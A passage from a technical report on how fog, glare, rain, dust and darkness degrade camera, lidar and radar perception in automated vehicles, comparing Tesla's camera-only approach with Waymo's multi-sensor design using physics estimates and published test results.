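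Spray and dust are patchier than fog, so β varies along the line of sight. The contrast law still gives a first estimate if β is integrated over that path. If a lorry throws up spray 5 metres deep with β = 0.3 per metre, the camera gets 22 percent of the contrast of objects behind it, the same as through 25 metres of fog with 50-metre visibility. A dust cloud 20 metres deep with β = 0.15 per metre leaves 5 percent. The road in front of the cloud may look clear, and a nearby weather station may record a visibility of several kilometres. Dust also absorbs more light than water droplets do, so a dust cloud can look brown or dark where fog would look white, and software trained on fog may not handle it well.

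At night, headlight reflections on a wet road form long vertical streaks in the image, which can saturate pixels where a pedestrian's legs would appear. The car's own headlights also light the road less effectively, because wet asphalt reflects much of their light forward and little back toward the camera.

### How a trained network fails

A detection network learns from labelled images which edges, shapes and textures indicate a car or a person. For each candidate object, it outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, and the system drops candidates that score below a threshold. When fog or glare weakens the edges, the network may produce no candidate, or one that scores below the threshold, and in both cases the planner receives no detection of the object.

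Lowering the detection threshold recovers some missed objects but causes more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, using an unmodified YOLOv8x detector and aiming to miss no more than 20 percent of objects. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25 percent of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses to about 19 percent throughout, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. They give no separate figure for sand, the closest of the four to road dust.

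Detection degraded far more at night. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects. Adjusting the threshold to bring the miss rate back to 20 percent produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner couldn't brake for all of them, but a real system could discard many by checking whether they persist from frame to frame.

The network can also give high confidence scores to wrong detections. Its training does not force it to give a low score to an image unlike any in its training data, so it may label a flare or a smeared drop as an object, or a lorry as something else. Such errors depend heavily on the choice of detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of five detectors with how often they were right. On a scale from 0 to 1,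 the average gap for DETR was 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night, while for three versions of YOLO it stayed below 0.03 in all conditions.

The calibration gap is measured only on the objects a detector reports, so a detector can have a small gap and still miss many objects. YOLO11m, one of the three well-calibrated detectors, found 55 percent of people on clear days and 36 percent at night.

### Measured losses

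Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. In the tests below by Panwar and colleagues and by Mahin and colleagues, a detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

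FogDrive provides the cleanest comparison because Panwar and colleagues rendered the same simulated scenes with and without fog. They tested the YOLOv8-m detector on 7,188 images at each fog density, with half the scenes by day and half by night. They also tried removing the fog from images before running the detector, and training the detector on foggy images instead of clear ones.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, fog removed first | Trained on fog of that density |
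|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

The fog-removal column shows results for a 2009 method that needs no training. A modern network did no better overall, although its pictures looked much closer to the clear originals. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. In the 50-metre fog, the detector trained on clear images found 25 percent of vehicles, down from 62 percent, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81 to 69 percent.

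The last column shows a surprising result at 100 metres, where the detector trained on fog did better than the original detector in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that fog hides distracting background but leaves vehicles within 100 metres, the only ones they counted, just about visible. Much of the loss in the first column therefore comes from unfamiliar images rather than missing information. This is encouraging for developers, but the test was easy because the simulated fog followed the contrast law exactly, each detector was tested only at the density it had trained on, and there were no pedestrians.

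Results on real images are less consistent. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad conditions. YOLO11m's mean average precision (mAP) fell by 24 percent in rain and 54 percent at night, but did not fall in fog.

The ACDC results do not show that fog is harmless. ACDC does not record how dense its fog was, and the clear images came from a different collection, with other streets and cameras. The average also gives each class of object equal weight, so a rise in detection of buses hid a 10 percent fall in detection of people, even though the foggy images contained only 23 buses. FogDrive is the better guide to how losses grow with fog density, while ACDC is useful as evidence that rain and darkness can reduce detection more than moderate fog does.

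There is much less evidence on real sun glare. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a 2023 dataset called GLARE, which has 2,157 dashboard-camera images of traffic signs around Orlando. In most of them, the glare is in the sky and not over the sign. More recent tests often add artificial glare to images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, added a bright spot to finished images and capped pixel values at 255, the maximum for an 8-bit image. This imitates a saturated patch, but it leaves out the camera's exposure control and any detail the sensor had recorded before processing. Such tests can compare detectors, but they can't establish how far away a particular car can detect objects when facing a low sun.

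### Tesla's "direct photon counting"

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Colin Langan, a Wells Fargo analyst, asked how a camera-only system would get around sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that Tesla used "direct photon count", which bypassed the image signal processor, the stage that turns sensor readings into a viewable picture, so a car could drive "pretty much straight at the sun". He thought the car probably saw slightly better than the average person in fog, but he did not mention dust.

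Musk described something closer to feeding the network raw data, the sensor's readings before processing, than to the single-photon detector the name suggests. Researchers outside Tesla have studied this for years, and part of the reasoning is sound. *FreqAdapt* (2026) explains that standard processing compresses the readings into 8 bits, or 256 levels, and loses detail in shadows and highlights. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in bright areas where the green channel is close to saturation, the red channel may still show an object's outline.

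The example of the person in fog shows how much this could help. At 50 metres in the 50-metre fog, the person and the road differ in brightness by 50 units out of roughly 10,000. If the fog's brightness is at the top of an 8-bit scale, this difference is about one level, which compression or noise removal could easily erase. In 12-bit raw data, it is about 20 levels.

Finer levels don't help once the signal is weaker than the noise. Photons arrive at random intervals, so a pixel that collects 10,000 on average varies by about the square root of that number, or 100, from one exposure to the next. If each unit is one photon, the 50-unit difference is half the noise in a single pixel. A person at that distance covers about a hundred pixels in a FogDrive camera, and averaging over them reduces the noise to about 10, so the person is still detectable in principle. At 100 metres, the difference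 is 2.5 units and the person covers about 25 pixels, which leaves noise of 20. Most of the light that would have revealed the person doesn't reach the camera, and the fog's own light obscures the rest.

Similarly, software can correct for glare only until the pixels saturate. In the earlier example, where pixels fill at 30,000 units, a veil of 20,000 leaves the person at 22,000 and the road at 23,000. Software with access to the raw values can subtract the veil and stretch the difference. If the veil is 40,000, every pixel reads 30,000 and the person is absent from the raw data too. A shorter exposure might have prevented this, but no later processing can reverse it. Stray light arises in the optics and saturation in the sensor, both before the stage that Tesla bypasses.

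Measurements fit this fairly well. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024) compares raw and processed versions of the same real photographs, using a stricter score out of 100. Raw data raised the score from 37.0 to 37.7 in normal conditions, from 32.9 to 36.1 in rain and from 27.2 to 28.4 in fog. Wang and colleagues got larger gains with a network designed for raw data, from 21.0 to 26.7 in normal conditions and from 14.4 to 18.4 in fog. But their score was 31 percent lower in fog than in normal conditions both before and after the improvement, so the gains did not make detection less sensitive to fog.

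Neither study tested a Tesla, and Tesla has published little that would allow a direct check. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) reports that in May Musk posted two images of the same scene, one washed out by the sun and the other showing cars and lane markings. If the second came from the same exposure, the sensor had recorded detail that ordinary processing discarded. One chosen scene isn't enough to establish how often that happens, or whether FSD detects the cars in time.

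Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated 22 July, covers a presentation it gave NHTSA on photon counting, including data from low-visibility situations. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In its letter that July, the agency asked for test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon counting was installed in each crashed car and would have improved detection. Musk had called it a breakthrough made "some time ago", so it is unclear whether the car at Rimrock had it in 2023.

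Tesla's reported camera changes on older cars might address problems that software can't. A better lens coating would reduce stray light, and a sensor with a wider dynamic range would saturate at a higher brightness. But the April 2026 statement, as Transport Topics reports it, doesn't specify the new parts or the number of cars. New cameras could also require new training. According to *RAWild* (2026), raw data varies much more between sensors than processed images do, so a network trained on one generation of cameras may do worse with the next.

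Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that, on the same call, Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built from early 2019 to early 2023 have computers and cameras that are not good enough for unsupervised driving. The 2021 Model Y in the Rimrock crash dates from that period. Musk was speaking about unsupervised driving in general, not glare, but his admission makes it harder to assume that a claim about Tesla's cameras in 2025 holds for every car that runs FSD.

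## Estimating what lidar and radar lose in fog and rain

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work in the dark, and a low sun affects them much less than it affects cameras. But their signals have to cross the fog or rain twice, on the way out and on the way back. In dense fog, this reduces lidar's range to a few tens of metres. Fog hardly affects radar. Heavy rain and wet surfaces affect it more, and it has other weaknesses in any weather.

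### The lidar equation

When a target is large enough to fill the laser beam, the power that returns from distance R is

P = K·ρ·e^(−2αR) / R²

K combines the laser's power, the size of the receiving lens and other properties of the sensor. ρ is the share of light that the target reflects, and α is the extinction coefficient. The exponent contains a 2 because the light travels to the target and back. The R² appears because the target scatters light in many directions, and the lens catches a smaller share of it from further away. A thin post fills only part of the beam, so it returns less light and its echo fades faster with distance.

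Suppose a lidar can just detect a certain object at 200 metres in clear air. In fog, it can detect the same object out to the distance at which the returned power falls to the same minimum:

e^(−2αR) / R² = 1 / 200², or R·e^(αR) = 200

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre and the solution is about 31 metres, because e^(0.06 × 31) is about 6.4 and 31 × 6.4 is about 200. The table gives the results of the same calculation for thinner fog and for a case where ten times as much power returns.

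| Visibility | Range for an object detectable at 200 m in clear air | Range with ten times the returned power |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 m | 632 m |
| 1,000 m | 134 m | 276 m |
| 200 m | 70 m | 114 m |
| 100 m | 48 m | 72 m |
| 50 m | 31 m | 44 m |

The extra power could come from a stronger laser or a more reflective object. A white van that reflects 90 percent of the light returns nine times as much as a dark one that reflects 10 percent. In clear air, ten times the power adds more than 400 metres of range, but in the densest fog it adds only 13 metres. A manufacturer's figure for clear-weather range is therefore a poor guide to how far the lidar will reach in fog.

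The calculation assumes that the fog is uniform, that it doesn't change the receiver's noise, and that the target reflects equally well wet or dry. It also assumes that fog removes infrared laser light at the same rate as visible light. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites a laboratory study that supports this last assumption. In fog and smoke with a visibility below 500 metres, the study found that the rate did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres.

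The 31 metres is the greatest distance at which a single pulse can produce a detectable echo. Software usually needs several points on an object before it can recognise a car or a person, so the detection range of the whole system is shorter. The calculation also leaves out the light that the fog scatters back.

### False points and lost echoes

Each fog droplet returns a little light to the sensor, and the nearest ones return the most. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) sets the backscatter coefficient at 0.046 divided by the visibility. With that coefficient, a visibility of 50 metres and a 10-nanosecond pulse, fog 5 metres from the sensor returns nearly 40 times as much light as a dark car 31 metres away.

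The two echoes arrive at different times, so a receiver could in principle tell them apart. But most lidars don't output the full record of returning light. They report only one, two or three peaks per pulse, each as a point. A lidar that reports only the strongest peak may show a false point in the fog a few metres ahead and miss the car.

Many lidars can report the last echo as well as the strongest. Fog usually lies in front of an obstacle, so the last echo is more likely to come from something solid. Bijelic and colleagues found that last echoes in fog matched the clear-weather scene better than the strongest echoes did, although they describe the strongest echo as more stable and accurate in general. On the bright test panels they used to measure maximum range, the choice of echo made almost no difference, probably because the wet panels reflected so strongly that their echo was both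 the strongest and the last.

A lidar that reports three echoes per laser ray still misses many objects in fog. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the full returning signal from an experimental lidar in a car park, with a fog machine between the sensor and cars 10 to 20 metres away. In their hardest setting, where the cars' echoes averaged less than 40 percent of their clear-air strength, the car's echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9 percent of the rays aimed at it. In the middle setting, where the echoes averaged 40 to 70 percent of that strength, this rose to 65.8 percent. A sensor that kept the full signal could recover some of the missing objects, as long as their echoes still stood out from the noise.

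Filters can remove false points from the lidar's output. Kaito, Zheng and Fujioka, in *Enhancing LiDAR Performance under Fog with Adaptive Multi-Echo and Feature-Based Filtering*, compare several echoes from each pulse and report removing up to about 99 percent of the noise in fog. A cleaner point cloud makes false braking less likely, but filtering can only use echoes the sensor kept, so it cannot restore a car whose echo never crossed the detection threshold.

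Dust, spray and exhaust produce more compact clouds, which can look like solid objects. Bijelic and colleagues cite field recordings in which lidar detected airborne dust and missed the obstacles behind it. The 20-metre dust cloud that leaves a camera 5 percent of an object's contrast leaves a lidar only 0.25 percent of the power it would get back in clear air, because the light crosses the cloud twice. An object that the lidar could detect at 200 metres in clear air would have to be within 10 metres to be detected, so the lidar would miss it anywhere behind the cloud.

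Spray behind a lorry forms a thinner layer. With the earlier figures of 5 metres for its depth and 0.3 per metre for its extinction coefficient, the same lidar could detect the same object up to about 45 metres away, but the spray would also return points that move with the lorry. Exhaust causes similar trouble in cold weather, when its water vapour condenses into a white plume behind a waiting car. The planner may keep the vehicle stopped if it treats the plume as solid, but ignoring every diffuse cluster of points could make it miss a person standing in the plume.

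Rain shows up in lidar data as scattered points because each drop is large enough to give a brief echo. Indoor tests exaggerate the effect. *LIBRE* (2020), a dataset recorded with many lidars in a Japanese weather chamber, contains vertical "rain pillars" where the lidars picked up the streams from individual sprinklers. Software tuned on chamber rain may therefore learn to filter out columns that natural rain doesn't form.

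### Wavelength, sunlight and dirty covers

Most automotive lidars use light at around 905 nanometres, which cheap silicon detectors can register. Others use 1,550 nanometres. *Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* explains that the longer wavelength is safer for the eye, so the laser may emit more power, but this wavelength needs costlier indium gallium arsenide detectors.

Reviews disagree about which lidar wavelength works better in fog. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* says 1,550 nanometres is less sensitive to fog. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites measurements in which a 905-nanometre rangefinder reached up to 60 percent further in fog, and says that water absorbs far more light at 1,550. The disagreement probably comes partly from what each comparison holds constant. Absorption puts 1,550 at a disadvantage when both lasers emit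 equal power, but its safety limit allows more power, which helps it when each laser runs at its own limit.

Lidar has a short range in dense fog at either wavelength, because the droplets are larger than both wavelengths and scatter both strongly. Even ten times the power adds only 13 metres of range when visibility is 50 metres. Zhan and Northrop, in *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, report that a 1,550-nanometre lidar still measured its target when visibility was below six metres. They tested it in an enclosed chamber, where the target was close, so the result doesn't establish a useful range on the road.

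Lidar might work better in fog at much longer wavelengths. In a laboratory test described in *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026), noise from dense fog completely hid a steel target from a near-infrared lidar 1.62 metres away, while a mid-infrared lidar measured the target's shape. The laboratory system is still far from being a sensor that could fit on a car.

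Direct sunlight adds noise to lidar because the sun emits at lidar wavelengths and the filter in front of the detector blocks most, but not all, of that light. If the remaining sunlight doubles the noise, an echo must be twice as strong to stand out. The 200-metre lidar then reaches 141 metres in clear air and 27 metres in the 50-metre fog. The loss is worst when the sun is almost directly behind the target, and a detector pointed straight at the sun can saturate. Elsewhere in the scene, lidar keeps working in glare that would blind a camera.

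Newer frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidars avoid most of this noise. They send out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, then mix the returning light with a copy of the beam. Sunlight doesn't match the copy, so it adds little noise. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes FMCW lidars as immune to the solar background, though more expensive than pulsed ones.

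*AevaScenes* (2026), which presents recordings from the manufacturer Aeva's FMCW lidars, also claims greater robustness in fog. Mixing may help the receiver detect a weak echo, but fog still reduces the light over the round trip by the factor e^(−2αR), as it does for every lidar. A gain in sensitivity adds only as much range as an equal gain in laser power.

Light also crosses the sensor's own cover twice, so a film of dirt or water that lets through half the light leaves a quarter of the power. That halves the range in clear air, from 200 metres to 100, and reduces it from 31 metres to 24 in the dense fog. Separate drops bend individual beams, which can leave holes in the point cloud or put points in the wrong place. A patch of mud blocks one sector entirely while the rest of the scan looks normal.

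### Lidar tests in fog

Bijelic and colleagues tested four 905-nanometre lidars, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, in a French fog chamber. A person walked test panels away from the sensors until the last point on them disappeared. Three of the lidars lost the panels at similar distances, and an older Velodyne model lost them at a shorter distance. Raising the laser power manually extended the range; the automatic control had used only level five of seven on average. The researchers suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog caused the automatic control to keep the power low. Better settings and the use of multiple echoes added only a few metres of range in total.

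Those sensors are now old, but Ritter (2025), who co-wrote the earlier benchmark, reports in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* that conventional sensors still degraded strongly in tests in 2024. For *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025) placed pallets, tyres, mannequins and cars along a 200-metre chamber and included a long-range lidar. According to Ritter, a co-author, methods that used lidar measured depth well in clear air but poorly in bad weather because of clutter in the point cloud. He favours gated cameras, which open their shutter only when light from a chosen distance arrives, and he helped develop them.

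Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, left sensors outdoors in England for two years beside weather instruments. During one natural fog, the lidar received more light from a bright target as visibility improved to about 750 metres, after which the amount levelled off. It also recorded more points on the target during the fog than afterwards, perhaps because moisture on the target scattered more light. Point counts are therefore a poor guide to how much signal a lidar has lost.

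Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a car with two Velodyne lidars through heavy artificial fog on a test track and estimated their range from how quickly echoes from the fog faded with distance. Lee divided 3.912 by the extinction coefficient. Lee calls 3.912 the 5 percent value, but it corresponds to a contrast of 2 percent. The usual constant would give a distance of about 14 metres. Lee checked the method against the distance at which the lidar first detected real objects and, after fitting a correction, found an average error of about two metres.

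The table compares these results with those from the lidar equation. For the equation's results, the last column shows in brackets the clear-air range used, which is assumed except for the Bijelic and Smith tests.

| Visibility | Lidar and target | Result | Lidar equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14 m | Velodyne VLP-32C on a test track, Lee | 17–19 m, estimated from fog echoes | 13 m (200 m) |
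| About 38 m | Velodyne HDL-32E, a figure cited in *MVDFusion*, a 2026 paper on vehicle detection | 15 m | 20 m (100 m) |
| 40 m | Four older lidars, panel reflecting 90 percent, Bijelic and colleagues | Under 25 m | 22 m (120 m) |
| About 50 m | 903 nm lidar, bright target less than 50 m away, Smith and colleagues | Target still detected | 45 m (660 m) |
| 50–60 m | Lidar facing pedestrians about 30 m away, Ritter | Pedestrians not detected | 31–35 m (200 m) |

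The 660 metres in the fourth row is three times the maker's figure of 220 metres for a target that reflects 10 percent, because a target nine times as reflective returns the same power from three times as far. The equation's predictions are within a few metres of most of the results. It slightly overestimates the range for the HDL-32E and for the pedestrians, as expected, because it leaves out backscatter. None of the results suggests that a current lidar can detect an ordinary car at 100 metres in 50-metre fog.

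The lidar maker Hesai says in *Rain and Fog Got You Down?* that, on its own test track, a vehicle 50 metres ahead was still clear in the point cloud when a camera had difficulty identifying it. The result is hard to judge because Hesai does not give the visibility during the test. It would be unremarkable at a visibility of 100 metres, where the lidar equation gives a detection range of about 48 metres for a fairly dark object and 72 metres for a bright one, but extraordinary at a visibility of 30 metres.

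### Radar in fog and rain

Fog droplets are roughly 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres across, so they scatter almost none of a radar's 4-millimetre waves. They do absorb a little, in proportion to the total amount of liquid water in the air. Fog with 50 metres' visibility holds about half a gram of water per cubic metre, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). For that amount, the model in ITU (2023) gives a loss of less than 2 decibels per kilometre, where a loss of 10 decibels would cut the power to a tenth.

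Radar therefore loses less than 0.4 decibels, or under a tenth of its power, on the way to a car 100 metres ahead and back. Lidar loses 52 decibels over the same path, which leaves about six millionths of its power. Dry dust grains are also tiny compared with radar's wavelength, so a dust cloud on a road should weaken radar only slightly.

Raindrops are a different matter, because they can be several millimetres across, comparable to the wave itself. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives the loss in decibels per kilometre as

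γ = k·r^a

where r is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 77 gigahertz, k is 1.132 and a is 0.7177 for a horizontally polarised wave. Rain at 10 millimetres per hour costs 5.9 decibels per kilometre, rain at 50 costs 18.8, and rain at 100 costs 30.9. To a car 150 metres ahead and back, the last two come to 5.6 and 9.3 decibels.

Rain shortens radar's range less than these figures may suggest. A radar beam is much wider than a car, so the wave spreads on the way out and back, and the returned power falls with the fourth power of distance. A small reduction in distance therefore offsets a large loss of signal. A radar that can just detect a car at 250 metres in dry air can detect it at 172 metres in rain of 50 millimetres per hour, and at 148 metres in rain of 100. A pedestrian who returns a tenth as much power can be detected at up to about 140 metres in dry air and 99 metres in rain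 of 100 millimetres per hour.

Smith and colleagues measured larger losses. In rain above 100 millimetres per hour, mixed with some hail, the signal from a reflector 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, which made the reflector almost undetectable. The ITU formula accounts for about 11 of those decibels. The researchers' own model also underestimated the loss, and they suggest that the hail and the wet surfaces of the sensor and target may explain why. Over the whole day, the signal fell by about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At 50 millimetres per hour, that is a loss of 8 decibels, compared with 6.6 from the formula. Drops in the air explain most of the loss in ordinary heavy rain, but a smaller share of it in a cloudburst.

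During one foggy night, visibility stayed low but steady for hours, yet the radar signal kept weakening, and the signal from one of the three targets had not recovered after the fog cleared. The researchers attribute this to droplets or condensation building up on the radar and the targets. If a film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal by 9 decibels in total as it passes out and back, the radar's range falls by about 40 percent, even in clear air.

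### Radar and stopped cars

An automated vehicle may fail to brake for a stopped car in fog even when its radar receives a strong echo, because the software may not be able to tell what returned it. A radar antenna's angular resolution, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A 4-millimetre wave and a 10-centimetre antenna give 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. That angle spans 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, slightly more than the width of a typical motorway lane, so a car in the lane and a barrier beside it can merge into one echo. A lidar with a resolution of 0.1 degrees can separate points 17 centimetres apart at the same distance.

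Older automotive radars also measured height poorly or not at all, so they could not reliably distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge, an overhead sign or a metal plate in the road, all of which can return a strong echo from straight ahead. These unwanted echoes are called clutter, and they add to the ghost targets that indirect paths produce.

Radar separates moving vehicles from clutter by their speed, using the Doppler effect: the frequency of an echo shifts in proportion to how fast the object approaches or recedes. If a car drives at 30 metres per second behind another doing 25, it closes on that car at 5 metres per second and on anything stationary straight ahead at 30. This includes stopped cars, so radar can't distinguish them from the road by speed alone.

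Designers of older systems commonly dealt with this by discarding stationary echoes, or by reacting only to objects that the radar had previously detected moving. This prevented sudden braking under bridges and suited adaptive cruise control, which mainly has to follow moving traffic. It works badly in fog, where one of the main dangers is a queue or a crashed car that was already stationary when it came into range. The radar echo may be the only detection of that obstacle, and the filter can discard it.

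People crossing the road pose a related problem. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the Doppler shift shows only motion towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian walking straight across the car's path produces almost the same shift as the road behind, except for small shifts from the moving arms and legs.

### What imaging radar changes

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. It has many transmitters and receivers, and each pair of a transmitter and a receiver can act like a separate receiver, so 12 transmitters and 16 receivers can act like an array of 192 receivers. According to *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026), such arrays make it possible to measure elevation.

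A stationary echo's height and lane position help the software decide whether to keep or discard it. From a sensor half a metre above the road, the underside of a bridge 5 metres up appears about 2.6 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 100 metres, while a stopped car appears roughly level. A radar that can resolve 2 degrees vertically can tell them apart at that distance, but not at 200 metres, where the difference is only about 1.3 degrees. If the radar has a horizontal resolution of 1 degree, it can also place the car within 1.7 metres at 100 metres, which is usually enough to tell which lane it is in.

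Two radars can recover some of the sideways motion that a single radar misses. The stereo paper describes how to calculate an object's full velocity by comparing the angles and Doppler shifts measured at two separate sensors, and reports that this improved detection. The sensors must be precisely aligned.

Imaging radar held up well in real rain when *4DRaL* (2026) tested it on place recognition, in which software matches a new scan to a stored one to work out where the vehicle is. Radar scored 88.4 percent at night, 90.1 percent in moderate rain and 88.1 percent in heavy rain. Lidar did better than radar in normal weather but worse in moderate and heavy rain because of noise. These results don't show how well radar detects obstacles in rain, the task that matters most, because place recognition uses echoes from the whole scene and can succeed even if a stopped car in the lane produces only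 two or three weak points.

The older limits also remain in milder form. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* describes returns that are still sparse and uneven, limited accuracy in elevation, and false or unstable echoes from reflections and interference. Software trained on one radar may learn that radar's signal processing and do worse with another. Simulations do little to settle how imaging radar performs in fog, since Panwar and colleagues also left their radar data unchanged, reasoning that fog would have a negligible effect. That assumption is reasonable for fog in the air, but it doesn't account for condensation on the radar's cover.

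### Cameras, lidar and radar compared

The table rates how much each condition reduces a sensor's performance compared with clear daylight. Radar loses the least, but it has the lowest resolution to begin with. Its ratings cover only signal loss, and the software that filters out clutter may still discard the echo from a stopped car. The lidar figures assume an object detectable at 200 metres in clear air, and the radar ranges assume a car detectable at 250 metres in dry air.

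| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | Severe. Stray light cuts contrast, and saturated pixels hold no information | Slight to moderate. Noise shortens the range, mainly towards the sun | None |
| Dense fog, 50 m visibility | Severe. A dark object keeps 5% of its contrast at 50 m | Severe. Range of about 31 m before backscatter, plus false points | Slight. Under 0.4 dB to a car at 100 m and back, but condensation can add more |
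| Heavy rain, 50 mm per hour | Moderate with a clean lens, severe with drops on it | Moderate. Weaker echoes, false points and a wet cover | Moderate. Range falls from 250 m to about 172 m, or less with a wet cover |
| Dense dust cloud | Severe. Contrast falls as in fog and can change within a few metres | Severe. The cloud returns echoes and hides what is behind it | Slight, unless dirt builds up on the cover |
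| Darkness | Severe away from lamps and headlights. One detector's score fell by 54% | None. Less background light means slightly less noise | None |

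## Choosing between cameras alone and a mix of sensors

Tesla's current cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's use cameras, lidar and radar. Each company has a commercial reason to defend its choice. Tesla has sold millions of cars that would be expensive to refit, and Waymo has spent almost two decades building its system.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk's best-known argument for relying on cameras alone is that people already drive by sight. "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," he wrote in a 2021 post quoted by Contrary Research, and he concluded that cameras and artificial neural nets were the way to a general solution. Engineers design signs, brake lights and traffic signals for human eyes, using light and colour that radar can't detect and lidar mostly can't either. Every automated car therefore needs good computer vision, and the dispute is about how much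 other sensors add to it.

Elon Musk thinks adding other sensors to cameras can make perception worse. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked on 10 April 2021. He chose vision, which he said was much more precise, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021). In another post that day, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, he argued that cameras deliver vastly more data per second, so radar has to improve the signal enough to justify the complexity of integrating it. By 2025 he was making the same argument against lidar, calling the problem "sensor contention", Futurism reports.

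The objection is partly valid. If a car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, each extra sensor adds false alarms. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's approach, concedes that badly fused data add noise.

Tesla also argues that data and software can close the remaining gap. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA quotes a post in which Tesla said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare". That rate is about 200 million miles a day, roughly as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver in total. The FogDrive simulations by Panwar and colleagues partly support Tesla, since training on foggy images recovered most of the performance their detector had lost, but training can't help a detector find an object that left no trace in the image.

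Cameras are cheap. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate that all the sensors on a Tesla cost $400. If a camera-only system were safer than human drivers, many more cars could have that benefit because of its low price.

### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo (2026) wrote in August, after more than 200 million miles of driving, that "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." It says that lidar measures the shape of the scene, cameras identify what is in it, and each sensor compensates when another is weak. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres. Waymo (2025) also describes automated cleaning and heating elements, which matter because a wet or dirty cover impairs every kind of sensor.

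Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, responds to the argument from data in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying, "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is the right kind of comparison, but it comes from a company that has already chosen to use all three.

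In Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that "weak sensing" reaches a safety ceiling long before it becomes superhuman. By that argument, a camera-only car could still drive about as well as a person. But people crash in fog and glare, and a car that only matched human sight would have many of the same crashes. In the Rimrock crash, for example, police concluded that the sun was in the driver's eyes.

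Camera-only systems are also weaker at judging distance, because they have to infer it. Kilian Weinberger, who has researched the problem, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that Tesla's front cameras sit too close together to triangulate well. He thinks Tesla probably trains its networks to pick up visual cues to depth. Fog and glare weaken these cues, so the distance estimate is likely to get worse along with detection.

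Musk conceded in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision," according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*. He added that no such radar existed when Tesla chose cameras alone, and that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. High-resolution imaging radar is now widely available, so his first reason no longer holds, even if it was sound in 2021.

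### How Tesla dropped radar

Tesla once made nearly the opposite argument. In September 2016 it announced that radar, which it had fitted to all its cars since October 2014 to supplement the camera, would become a primary sensor. In the announcement, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Tesla pointed out that radar waves pass easily through fog, dust, rain and snow. It said the car should almost always brake correctly, even if a UFO landed on a motorway in zero visibility, and would be able to do so "without requiring the camera to confirm" the object.

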